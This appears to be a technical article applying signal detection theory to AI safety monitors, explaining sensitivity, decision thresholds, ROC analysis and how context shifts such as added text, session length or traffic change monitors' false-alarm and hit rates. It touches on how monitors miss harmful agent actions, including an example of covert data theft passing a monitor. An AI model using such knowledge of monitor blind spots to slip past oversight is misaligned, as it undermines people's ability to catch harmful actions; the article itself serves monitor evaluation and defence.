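# Do context shifts make AI safety monitors less able to discriminate, or only move their decision threshold?

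## Sensitivity, response bias and the monitor's threshold

An AI safety monitor is a system that reads another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and decides whether to raise an alarm. Companies run monitors on chatbots to keep users from getting dangerous help, and on software agents that read email, edit files and run code with little supervision. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes the monitor as the standard safeguard against two kinds of attack on such agents. A user may split a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, or somebody may plant an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email.

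Monitors sometimes pass harmful work and sometimes flag harmless work. How often they make each error depends partly on the context of the item being judged, which may differ from the context in which developers set the threshold. If errors increase after the context changes, the monitor may have become worse at telling harmful from harmless work, or it may discriminate as well as before but require more or less evidence before flagging. Resetting the threshold can correct a tendency to flag too much or too little, but it cannot restore a lost ability to discriminate.

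Signal detection theory separates these two sources of error. Radar engineers drew its characteristic curve during the Second World War to judge how well a receiver picked out enemy objects. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, dates the earliest papers on the theory to 1954 and places them in the mathematics of signals sent through noisy channels. In the same year, Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the theory to human vision. The underlying idea already existed in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in the nineteenth century that the same weight feels randomly heavier or lighter each time it is lifted. Medicine later adopted the method for diagnostic tests, and machine learning now uses the same curve to assess classifiers.

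### What a monitor takes in and gives out

A monitor reads some part of another system's work, which may be a user's request, a reply, a single action, or the transcript of a trajectory, the full record of an agent's steps on a task. It can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading that reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The monitor usually outputs a score, with higher numbers indicating more suspicion, and an alarm is raised when the score crosses a threshold.

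A general-purpose language model can do the scoring if given suitable instructions. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can spot trouble in planned actions, prompts a model to act as an AI monitor, write down its thoughts and finish with a number from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means certainty that the agent has done something unacceptable, 0 means certainty that it has not, and 50 means having no idea. The prompt suggests treating the score as a probability and calls for precise values, not just multiples of five or ten.

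A trained classifier is a model whose weights developers have adjusted for the judging task. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes several that Anthropic fine-tuned from its Claude models to judge exchanges between a user and a chatbot, including one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

In the same work, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model they wanted to protect. A probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations instead of its text. This one resisted attacks better than the smallest of the separate classifiers and almost as well as the Haiku one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probes began as a tool for finding out what information a frozen model's internal states contain, and only later became safety monitors. Probes are attractive because they reuse computation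 that the monitored model has already done, and so add little of their own.

Developers generally set the threshold on a sample of traffic before deployment. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they chose thresholds that gave a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares probes that score each token as it arrives with language models that give integer scores to chunks of a session. It sets all its thresholds on one validation set and counts a session as flagged as soon as any chunk crosses the threshold. Integer scores make the threshold slightly harder to set, because when many items tie at the same score, lowering the threshold by one integer can overshoot the intended false alarm rate.

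### Four outcomes and two distributions

Each judgment has one of four outcomes. Flagging a harmful item is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a benign item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Together, these two rates summarize all four outcomes. In machine learning, the hit rate is called recall or the true positive rate, and the false-alarm rate is called the false positive rate. In medicine, the hit rate is called "sensitivity", but signal detection theory uses that word for something else.

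The scores of many benign items can be pictured as one bell curve and those of many harmful items as another, further to the right. The curves overlap because some harmless work looks alarming and some harmful work looks routine. The threshold is a vertical line through both. The share of the harmful curve to the right of the line is the hit rate, and the share of the benign curve to the right is the false-alarm rate. Moving the line left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers both. The hit rate can rise without more false alarms only if the curves overlap less.

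Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the means to the threshold, in the same units. A positive c means reluctance to flag and a negative c means readiness to flag, a tendency that psychologists call response bias. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that recover both quantities from the two error rates:

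d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For any number x, Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x, so Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−2) is about 0.023. The function z is the inverse of Φ. Given a share, it returns the x below which that share lies, so z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.023) is about −2.

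The formulas follow from how the hit and false-alarm rates depend on the threshold. If the benign mean is μ_B, the harmful mean is μ_H, their common standard deviation is σ and the threshold is t, then the hit rate is Φ((μ_H − t)/σ) and the false-alarm rate is Φ((μ_B − t)/σ). Since z is the inverse of Φ, applying it to the two rates gives (μ_H − t)/σ and (μ_B − t)/σ. Their difference is d′ = (μ_H − μ_B)/σ, which does not depend on t. Their average, with the sign reversed, is the distance from the midpoint of the two means to t, in units of σ.

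Some sources, including the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses its meaning. Papers on language models mostly keep it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models choose to act, uses the two formulas above and treats a positive c as conservative.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from very high to very low. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve, called the operating point. A monitor that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100 can produce up to 100 points between the corners of the plot, because a threshold can be set between any two neighbouring scores. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses language models' confidence levels in the same way, as "virtual" criteria.

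The area under the curve, AUC, is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that cannot discriminate at all and 1 for a perfect one. When the two bell curves have the same spread, it follows directly from d′:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

The √2 appears because the comparison involves two scores, each with its own random variation. Their difference has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, and Φ gives the probability that it is positive. If the spreads are unequal, the three formulas must be changed.

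Accuracy depends on both sensitivity and bias. In an example from the Encyclopedia, two people try to recognise faces they saw earlier, in a test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One gets 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones right. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to have seen half of the new ones, for an overall score of 74%. d′ is about 2 for both, so the second person's lower score doesn't reflect a poorer memory. It comes from a difference in c, which is 0 for the first person and about −1 for the second.

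In 1949, a president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which disturbed the profession. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the disagreement turned out to be partly due to differing response biases. Radiologists were then instructed to go through all images with a liberal criterion and re-examine the positives with a conservative one. Two-stage monitors follow much the same plan, with a low-compute classifier screening everything and a higher-compute one re-examining what the first flags.

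### A worked example

Suppose that at calibration the benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the developers set the threshold at 2. The monitor then flags 2.3% of benign items and 84% of harmful ones. The formulas give d′ = 1 − (−2) = 3, which is the distance between the means, and c = −½(1 − 2) = 0.5, which is how far the threshold lies above their midpoint of 1.5.

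The context then changes while the threshold stays fixed. In one version, the new context makes everything look more suspicious and adds 1 to every score. In another, it lowers every harmful score by 1 and leaves benign scores unchanged, as might happen if the surroundings make harmful work look more ordinary. The last row of the table uses the original scores with a lower threshold.

| Situation | Benign mean | Harmful mean | Threshold | False alarms | Hits | d′ | c | −z(false-alarm rate) | AUC |
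|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 84% | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Context raises both means | 1 | 4 | 2 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Context lowers the harmful mean | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Developers lower the threshold | 0 | 3 | 1 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.98 |

When both means rise, a reviewer receives almost 1,600 false alarms per 10,000 benign items instead of about 230, although the monitor separates harmful from benign items just as well as before. Raising the threshold to 3 restores the original 2.3% false-alarm rate and 84% hit rate. If only the harmful mean drops, no threshold can restore both rates. Lowering the threshold to 1 would recover the 84% hit rate but raise the false-alarm rate to 15.9%. The best threshold then depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common harm is.

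Deployed monitors often have thresholds further out in the tail than this. If nearly all of WildChat is benign, a refusal rate of 0.1% on it puts the threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above the benign mean. A monitor with a d′ of 3 would catch only 46% of harmful items at that threshold, even though its AUC is 0.98. If the scores of benign and harmful items all rose by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate would increase about eighteenfold, to 1.8%. These figures are illustrative, because scores may not follow a normal distribution so far from the mean, but they suggest that a modest rise in scores could produce more false alarms than a team of reviewers could handle.

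### Why c can mislead

In the row where only the harmful mean falls, the threshold stays at 2 and the monitor flags benign items exactly as often as before. The criterion c still doubles from 0.5 to 1, because it is measured from the midpoint between the two means, which falls with the harmful mean. Someone who read c as the monitor's "caution" would wrongly conclude that the monitor had become more reluctant to flag.

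The remedy is to also report the threshold's distance from the benign mean, −z(false-alarm rate), which stays at 2 in that row. Landy uses the letter c for this distance, so "criterion" can mean different things in different papers. Landy's chapter shows that the measure is useful when an experiment mixes strong and weak signals at random. The observer cannot know which strength is coming, so cannot set a separate threshold for each. The distance from the noise mean is correctly the same for every strength, while the distance from the midpoint would vary with strength.

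This second number can also mislead. Suppose a new context makes only benign work look worse, raising its mean from 0 to 1. The threshold stays where it was, but its distance from the benign mean shrinks to 1, false alarms rise to 15.9% and d′ falls to 2. Neither measure of the threshold's position is reliable alone, but together with d′ they at least show which curve has moved relative to the threshold.

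### A moved threshold and a common slide

The two rows of the table with 15.9% false alarms and 97.7% hits match on every measure, although the context raised all the scores in one and the developers lowered the threshold in the other. Hit and false-alarm rates show only where the threshold lies relative to the two distributions, not the absolute position of any of them.

Psychologists have often overlooked that a change in perception can shift c just as a change in the cut-off can. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrated this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. They simulated ten observers who judged whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). The illusion raised or lowered the perceived length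 by 13%, while the cut-off between "short" and "long" stayed at 6 cm. The effect was purely perceptual by construction, but it changed c and left d′ the same. When they removed the illusion and moved the cut-off instead, both measures had similar values.

Witt and colleagues add that if a manipulation shifts only the signal distribution, the effect will appear in d′ and c will reflect decisions alone. The claim about c holds when c is measured from the benign mean, but it cannot hold when c is measured from the midpoint, as the worked example shows.

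The ambiguity is often easier to resolve for AI monitors than for people. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* notes that nobody can tell a changed criterion from changed internal responses without a direct measure of the observer's internal state, which neural recordings can sometimes provide. A probe or a trained classifier logs its score, and its threshold is a number that stays fixed unless someone changes it. So when a study finds that context "biases" a monitor with a fixed numerical threshold, this usually means that both score distributions shifted together.

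Prompted models are harder to interpret. A model that answers only "harmful" or "benign" has no visible score, and any threshold it applies is internal. A model that gives a number from 0 to 100 has a visible score, but context may raise that score either by supplying more apparent evidence of harm or by changing how the model uses the scale. This ambiguity barely affects how to correct the monitor, since a new threshold corrects a uniform shift whatever its cause, but it limits what anyone can claim about the cause.

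### Kinds of context shift

A context shift occurs when what surrounds the item being judged, or the kind of traffic the item comes from, changes between calibration and use. The shift can affect the monitor's score through the surrounding text, length or traffic.

Surrounding text is anything else the monitor reads with the item, such as earlier turns of a conversation, retrieved documents, a statement of how common harm is, or an explanation attached to the work. The item stays the same, so an experimenter can compare the monitor's judgments with and without the added text. *Represented but misread* (2026), which had language models judge whether texts came from an AI, concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and its prompt together. Added text might also affect sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes both possibilities for a language model that checks another system's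 recommendations. A long and rigorous-looking record of the work could make real errors harder to catch, which would lower d′, or it could raise doubt about sound and flawed work alike, which would shift c towards rejection.

Surrounding text can also help a monitor. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent copying an image, which is harmless during a backup but malicious during covert data theft. A monitor given only the low-level actions classified a covert transfer as benign, while one also given the agent's written reasoning flagged it.

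Length is the amount of material the monitor has to get through, or the number of separate scores that feed one decision. A harmful step may sit among five others or five hundred. Length can change the scores, and it also creates more opportunities for a false alarm if the rule flags a session when any chunk crosses the threshold. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the block rate of auto mode, the coding agent's alternative to manual permissions, stayed flat however long the session ran. This suggests that false alarms did not rise with length, but it is weak evidence about hits, because rare harmful actions contribute little to the block rate. In the worked example, if one action in a thousand is harmful and a fall in the harmful mean cuts hits from 84% to 50%, the share of all actions flagged falls from 2.36% to 2.32%, which would be hard to notice.

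Traffic is the population from which the items come, including the users, their languages, the tasks they set and the methods of attack. When traffic changes, the score distributions can move even if the monitor treats each individual item exactly as before, because the items themselves are different. A threshold that yields 0.1% false alarms on chatbot conversations may yield a different rate on the transcripts of coding agents, whose harmless work may be full of deleted files and passwords. If only the proportion of harmful items changes, the hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c all stay the same, provided each item is scored independently and the items within each class stay the same. The proportion of alarms that are real does change.

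## How an experiment separates the two kinds of error

An experimenter needs to score the same harmful and benign items in every context. Those scores can show whether a context shift made the monitor less able to discriminate or only moved its operating point. The calculations are short, but several features of ordinary data can make one kind of change look like the other.

### The minimum design

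The experimenter first collects harmful and benign items and places each one in every context. In a study of earlier conversation turns, for example, the monitor scores each request once alone and once with the added turns. If the contexts held different items, d′ might fall only because one set was harder. The criterion would be just as hard to compare, because c is measured from a midpoint that depends on the items in the sample. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* raises this objection to comparing criteria across benchmarks that have only yes/no labels.

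That study asks language models whether using a certain tool is wise, and many of its questions come in sets of four. In one set, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier each appear in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. All four answers depend on the same two facts, what the tool does and what the room needs, so a model that approves of humidifiers everywhere gets half of the humidifier questions wrong. A test set for monitors could follow the same pattern, with an agent that either deletes or keeps a customer's records after the customer has asked for one or the other. A monitor that gives every deletion a high score, whatever the customer wanted, would do no better than chance.

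The monitor should give graded scores where it can. A yes/no verdict yields only one point on the ROC curve, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot test the assumptions behind d′ with yes/no data. If a prompted model answers only in one word, the experimenter can often use the difference between the model's internal scores for "Yes" and "No" as a graded score.

When a model answers in one word, its apparent criterion may also reflect a preference for that word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* checked for this by reversing the question, so that "No" meant "use the tool". A preference for "No" raises the apparent criterion under one wording and lowers it under the other, so the average of the two criteria gives the threshold on the evidence, and half their difference gives the preference for the word. In four of the 16 models tested, this preference accounted for most of the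 apparent reluctance to act. The other 12 were still conservative after it was removed. The equivalent check for a monitor is to ask both "Is this harmful?" and "Is this safe?"

From the scores, the experimenter draws one ROC curve per context and marks where the deployed threshold falls on each. If the curves coincide but the marked points differ, a new threshold will correct the problem. If one curve lies below the other, the monitor discriminates less well in that context, though the marked point can also shift at the same time.

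An experiment should report the hit rate at the intended false-alarm rate alongside the AUC. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) make this argument about medical tests in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*. The AUC measures how well a test can tell which of two patients is sick, but doctors never face that task, and often only the low false-positive rates matter.

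Finally, the experimenter computes confidence intervals for the changes in d′ and c, not just for their values in each context, usually with the bootstrap. A program draws items at random with replacement, recomputes both changes, repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The draw must keep together all versions of an item and all items made from the same task, because they are not independent. Janes and colleagues do the same with newborn hearing tests, resampling both ears of a child together. They also advise drawing separately from the cases and the controls if the study fixed the number of each.

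This design suits context shifts that add text or length. It cannot be fully applied when the traffic itself changes, because the items are then different.

### Why simpler measures leave the question open

In the worked example, the context lowered only the scores of harmful cases. The hit rate fell from 84% to 50%, and d′ also fell. If all the scores had dropped by 1, the hit rate would still have fallen to 50%, but d′ would have stayed the same, and lowering the threshold would have restored the original performance.

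The false-alarm rate alone also cannot separate the two kinds of error, because it rises by the same amount whether all scores go up or only the benign ones do.

Accuracy combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into one number, so it can't show whether a monitor discriminates less well or its threshold has effectively moved. With equal numbers of harmful and benign items, the monitor is right 91% of the time at calibration. If all scores rise by 1, there are seven times as many false alarms, but accuracy stays at 91% because the extra hits make up for the extra false alarms. Accuracy drops to 75% if all scores fall by 1, and to 74% if only the harmful scores do. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate doesn't help, because with equal numbers that difference is accuracy on another scale.

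*Sensitivity or Criterion?* reports a case from When2Call, a benchmark of whether models call a software tool only when they should. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it was needed, while Phi called it on most examples. The accuracies alone don't show that Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often.

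Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a monitor's stated probabilities match how often harm occurs, rather than its discrimination or its decision threshold. It sorts items into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the fraction of items that are harmful, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin. If 100 of 1,000 items are harmful, a monitor that gives every item a 10% probability of harm has an ECE of zero, even though it cannot discriminate at all. A monitor that gives every harmful item 60% and every benign one 30% separates them perfectly but has an ECE of 0.31. ECE can also change when only the proportion of harmful items changes and the hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c stay the same.

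### Pooling the contexts

Each context needs its own ROC curve, because pooling items across contexts can lower the AUC even when the monitor discriminates equally well in each one. For example, if a monitor has a d′ of 2 in each of two equally common contexts, and the second context raises every score by 1.5 standard deviations, the AUC is 0.92 within each context but about 0.87 in the pooled data.

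The loss comes from comparisons across contexts. Half of the time, a randomly chosen harmful item and a randomly chosen benign one come from the same context, and the harmful one scores higher with probability 0.92. In a quarter of cases, only the harmful item comes from the context with raised scores, and the probability is 0.99. In the remaining quarter, only the benign item's score is raised by 1.5, so the gap between the means is 0.5 and the probability is 0.64. The weighted average is 0.87.

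Pooling can also overstate how well a monitor discriminates. If the context with raised scores holds 80% of the harmful items and 20% of the benign ones, the pooled AUC is 0.96, because the context itself helps to predict harm. Janes and colleagues simulated both cases with a diagnostic test used at two medical centres, where healthy patients scored higher at one centre than at the other. When half the patients at each centre were ill, the pooled curve was lower than the curve for either centre. When the illness rates were 36% and 83%, and the centre with higher scores had the higher rate, the pooled curve overstated the test's accuracy.

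To correct for this, they give each harmful item a percentile, the share of benign items from its own context that score below it. These percentiles produce an adjusted ROC curve, and their average is the adjusted AUC. The adjusted curve is the one a monitor would achieve if each context had its own threshold, set to give the same false-alarm rate in every context. When harm is equally common in both contexts, the gap between 0.92 and 0.87 can therefore be read as the loss from using a single threshold rather than as a failure to discriminate within a context.

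### A threshold that varies from item to item

So far the threshold has been the same for every item in a context. If it varies at random, the monitor will appear to have lost sensitivity. Suppose the threshold for each item is t + e, where e is a normal random quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, in units of the spread of the scores. Flagging whenever x > t + e is the same as flagging whenever x − e > t. The quantity x − e has the same mean as x but a variance of 1 + σ², so

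observed d′ = d′/√(1 + σ²)

With σ = 1, a true d′ of 3 would be measured as 2.1. In the worked example, hits would fall from 84% to 76% and false alarms would rise from 2.3% to 7.9%, even though the average threshold is still 2. The measured c would shrink by the same factor as d′, from 0.5 to 0.35.

Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, demonstrated the effect with simulated observers who all had the same true sensitivity. The estimated d′ was 1.09 when the criterion was steady and lower when it drifted from trial to trial, although the estimate of the average criterion remained accurate. Hit and false-alarm rates cannot reveal that drift caused the drop. *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics*, which analyses hearing tests on ferrets, notes that signal detection theory does not distinguish a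 variable criterion from a broad sensory representation, since both lower d′.

A trained classifier with a fixed numerical threshold has no such variation in its cut-off, but its context may raise the scores of different items by different amounts, which is mathematically equivalent. For example, one retrieved document might add nothing to a score and another might add 2. If developers can record what determines the size of the increase, such as which document the monitor read, they can adjust the threshold to match and recover the lost sensitivity. If the increase is unpredictable, the sensitivity is lost for practical purposes.

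Repeated scoring helps when the variation comes from randomness in the monitor's own output. Averaging n independent scores of each item divides σ² by n, so four runs would raise the observed d′ in the example from 2.1 to 2.7. For people, Vloeberghs and colleagues instead use a model that relies on a slowly drifting criterion being similar on neighbouring trials, and it can recover the drift from as few as 500 trials per person. The model would be of little use for a monitor that judges each item in a fresh call, because nothing carries over from one item to the next.

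### Unequal spreads

The usual formula for d′ assumes that harmful and benign scores have the same spread. There is no particular reason why they should. Harmful work may include both blatant and well-hidden attacks, while the benign items are mostly routine. Suppose the benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Applying the usual formula at three thresholds gives three different answers:

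| Threshold | False alarms | Hits | d′ by the usual formula | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 69% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 3.0 | 1.9 |

Every row uses the same score distributions. If a context added 1 to every score from a monitor with a threshold of 2, its rates would move from the second row to the first, and the experimenter would report that d′ had fallen by half a unit. But raising the threshold to 3 would restore the original rates.

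The z-ROC reveals unequal spreads. It is the ROC curve with both rates converted by the function z. If the two distributions are normal, the points fall on a straight line:

z(hit rate) = (μ_H − μ_B)/σ_H + (σ_B/σ_H) · z(false-alarm rate)

The slope, s, is the benign standard deviation divided by the harmful one, so it is below 1 when harmful scores vary more than benign scores. In the example, the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 1.5. Landy warns against fitting the line by ordinary regression because both coordinates contain sampling error. Landy instead recommends maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the observed ratings most probable.

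The measure d_a takes the slope into account. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to language models' confidence in their answers, defines it as

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × intercept

The index d_a is the distance between the means of the two distributions divided by the root mean square of their standard deviations. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and it equals d′ when the standard deviations are equal. For normal distributions, the AUC is Φ(d_a/√2). In the example, d_a is 1.9 and the AUC is 0.91.

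Even d_a is not enough to assess a monitor that must keep false alarms very rare. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor in the table catches 48% of harmful items. A monitor with equal spreads and the same d_a of 1.9, and therefore the same AUC, catches only 12%. A context shift that changed the spreads could therefore greatly change how many harmful items a monitor catches without changing its AUC, which is another reason to report the hit rate at the intended false-alarm rate.

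### Rates of 0% and 100%

If a monitor flags none of the benign items in a test, its false-alarm rate is 0% and the z-score of that rate is minus infinity, so researchers apply a correction. One common method replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items in the class. Another, called log-linear, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and adds 1 to the number of items in each class. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, advocates of the log-linear method recommend using it whether or not any rate is extreme.

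The correction hardly matters for moderate rates. In Landy's example, an observer has 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in 60, and the log-linear method changes d′ from 1.17 to 1.15. But when there are no false alarms, the correction determines the estimate. Suppose a monitor catches 40 of 50 harmful items and flags none of 50 benign ones, both with and without added text. The log-linear d′ is 3.2 in both contexts, so the experimenter might conclude that sensitivity was stable.

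But the true false-alarm rate could have risen from 0.01% to 0.5%. With a true hit rate of 80% in both contexts, d′ would have dropped from 4.6 to 3.4, yet samples of 50 benign items would still show no false alarms in either context about three times in four. The estimated d′ would look stable because the same correction, half an item, is added to the false-alarm count in both contexts. The estimate also depends on sample size. With 500 benign items and still no false alarms, it would be almost 0.8 higher, so estimates from contexts with different numbers of benign items are not comparable.

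A study that reports d′ near the ceiling should also give the raw counts. More benign items help, and so do graded scores, which let an experimenter see benign scores moving towards the threshold before any of them cross it. Switching to AUC doesn't solve the problem, because perfect separation puts it at its maximum of 1.

### The change in d′ is harder to detect

If the harmful and benign items are independent samples, the standard error of d′ is twice that of c. The formula for d′ takes the difference between the two z values, while the formula for c takes half their sum. Because the errors in the two z values are independent, their sum and difference have the same variance, and halving the sum halves its standard error. The same ratio holds for the changes in d′ and c between contexts.

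Suppose an experimenter has 100 harmful and 100 benign items in each of two contexts, with hit rates near 84% and false-alarm rates near 16%. If the contexts use separate samples, the standard error of the change is about 0.30 for d′ and 0.15 for c. If the change of context actually lowered d′ by 0.4 and raised c by 0.4, the experimenter would find a statistically significant change in c about 76% of the time, but in d′ only about 26% of the time. The experimenter would therefore often wrongly report that only the criterion moved.

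This asymmetry is partly a matter of units. A change of 0.4 in c moves both z values by 0.4, while a change of 0.4 in d′ need only move each by 0.2. The asymmetry also disappears for some shifts. If the context lowers only the harmful mean, c changes by half as much as d′, and the two changes are equally easy to detect. The experimenter needs to decide in advance how large a fall in d′ would matter in use, and then check that the interval rules out a fall of that size, because a non-significant result does not rule it out.

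Using the same items in both contexts usually makes the estimated changes in d′ and c more precise, because differences between items cancel out, but the standard error for d′ remains twice that for c. Matching each harmful item with a benign twin changes this ratio. If the context shifts both twins' scores in the same direction, the errors in the two z values are positively correlated, so they partly cancel in d′ but add up in c. At a correlation of 0.6, the two standard errors are equal. Sets of matched items, like the humidifier questions, may therefore be worth the trouble for their precision alone.

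### Temperature as a test case

Jon-Paul Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (March 2026) tested whether changing a language model's temperature shifts only its criterion. Raising the temperature makes the model pick less likely words more often. In experiments on people, researchers can shift the criterion by changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms, without affecting what the observer can perceive. Cacioli registered in advance the prediction that temperature would work the same way, with c changing steadily as temperature changed and the AUC staying constant.

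Three fairly small models each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for 168,000 trials in all. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct had been trained to follow instructions, and Llama-3-8B-Base had not. A correct answer counted as "signal" and an incorrect one as "noise", and the score was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer. The AUC therefore measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than how well it worked as a monitor.

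The criterion moved as predicted, from about −2.9 at the lowest temperature to as high as −1.4 at the highest. But the AUC also rose for every model on both sets of questions, by between 0.07 and 0.15, when Cacioli had set 0.016 as the largest difference that would count as no change. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose, from 59% at 0.1 to 34% at 2.0 for the base model on one set of questions, so the higher AUC is not evidence of better knowledge.

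Cacioli's explanation is that temperature changes the answer as well as the confidence in it, and spreads the scores out. Spreading alone can't fully explain the result, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the change in the answers probably matters more. At a high temperature, many of the wrong answers may be strings of words that the model rates as improbable, which makes them easy to tell from right ones. The experiment used the same questions at each temperature but scored different answers, so it doesn't show how temperature would affect a monitor judging a fixed set of transcripts.

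The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, which means that the scores of correct answers varied more than those of incorrect ones. At temperature 1 on the larger question set, the slope was 0.63 for Llama-3-Instruct, 0.57 for Mistral and 0.78 for the base model. In the two instruction-trained models, the imbalance was greater than in human recognition memory, where the slope is typically about 0.8. If monitors' scores are distributed similarly, moving the threshold will often change the ordinary d′ even when sensitivity stays the same.

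The study's d_a values are less trustworthy than its AUCs. The printed formula for d_a is inconsistent with the study's definition of s. The fitted s for the base model is 1.17, but the z-ROC slope, which should estimate the same ratio, is 0.78. Mistral's d_a of 1.97 would imply an AUC of 0.92 if the scores were normally distributed, but the measured AUC was 0.71. Cacioli acknowledges that the scores are not normally distributed and that Mistral's d_a depends heavily on how they are binned.

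The paper bases two of its conclusions on these numbers. The first is that Mistral discriminates better than Llama-3-Instruct despite a worse ECE, but Mistral's AUC is lower (0.71 against 0.77). The second is that instruction training mainly shifted Llama's criterion and left its sensitivity unchanged. The two Llama models' d_a values differ by only 0.06, but their AUCs are 0.77 and 0.84, a gap four times the margin set for the temperature test.

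The experiment was also limited to compressed models with seven or eight billion parameters. In a manual check of 1,200 judgments, the automatic marking had rejected 30% of the correct answers, so the answers marked wrong included many right ones. The score also reflects fluency, not just truth. When Cacioli had the models score reference answers against their own mistakes, they mostly gave the mistakes the higher probability.

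A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to what a developer might try on a prompted monitor. Cacioli gave the instruction-trained models system prompts that told them to answer liberally or conservatively. The conservative prompt made them refuse 8% to 11% of the questions but moved c by no more than 0.11, while d_a fell by 0.11 to 0.25. The size of that fall is uncertain because of the problems with d_a, but the prompt did not change the threshold alone.

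## Earlier turns, retrieved documents and stated base rates

Text that precedes an item can change a language model's verdict on it, because the model produces its verdict from the internal state at the last position, which draws on the states at all earlier positions. Experiments have found signs that earlier text can shift all the scores uniformly, change the model's sensitivity, or add noise that raises or lowers the scores of single items. Some papers contain signs of more than one of these effects.

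### After an audit and a repair

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked whether a model judges work differently just after checking and repairing something else. Their task was mathematics, not safety, but it is structured like monitoring, in that a model reads a step-by-step solution and reports whether it contains an error. They used 929 correct and 929 faulty solutions, labelled by human annotators, with the same mix of sources in each group. Reporting an error in a correct solution is a false alarm.

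The researchers placed a finished exchange about a different problem before the solution to be judged. The exchange contained the model's own audit of a solution, a request for a corrected version, and the model's correction. The target solution and the instructions stayed byte-for-byte identical. Three models (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B) judged each item eight times under each of five wordings of the instruction. To save computation, the conditions with an earlier exchange used only 465 of the correct solutions.

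Any earlier text might change a verdict, so the researchers also ran a control that replaced the audit and repair with a filler exchange of the same length, in which the model restated a problem in its own words. Compared with this filler, the audit and repair lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The filler itself had no detectable effect in two of the models and raised false alarms by 1.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B.

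The table shows the rates for the main wording, without and with an earlier exchange, and the d′ and c calculated from them.

| Model | False alarms | Hits | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% → 15.7% | 90.8% → 90.5% | 2.23 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% → 19.7% | 90.1% → 88.5% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
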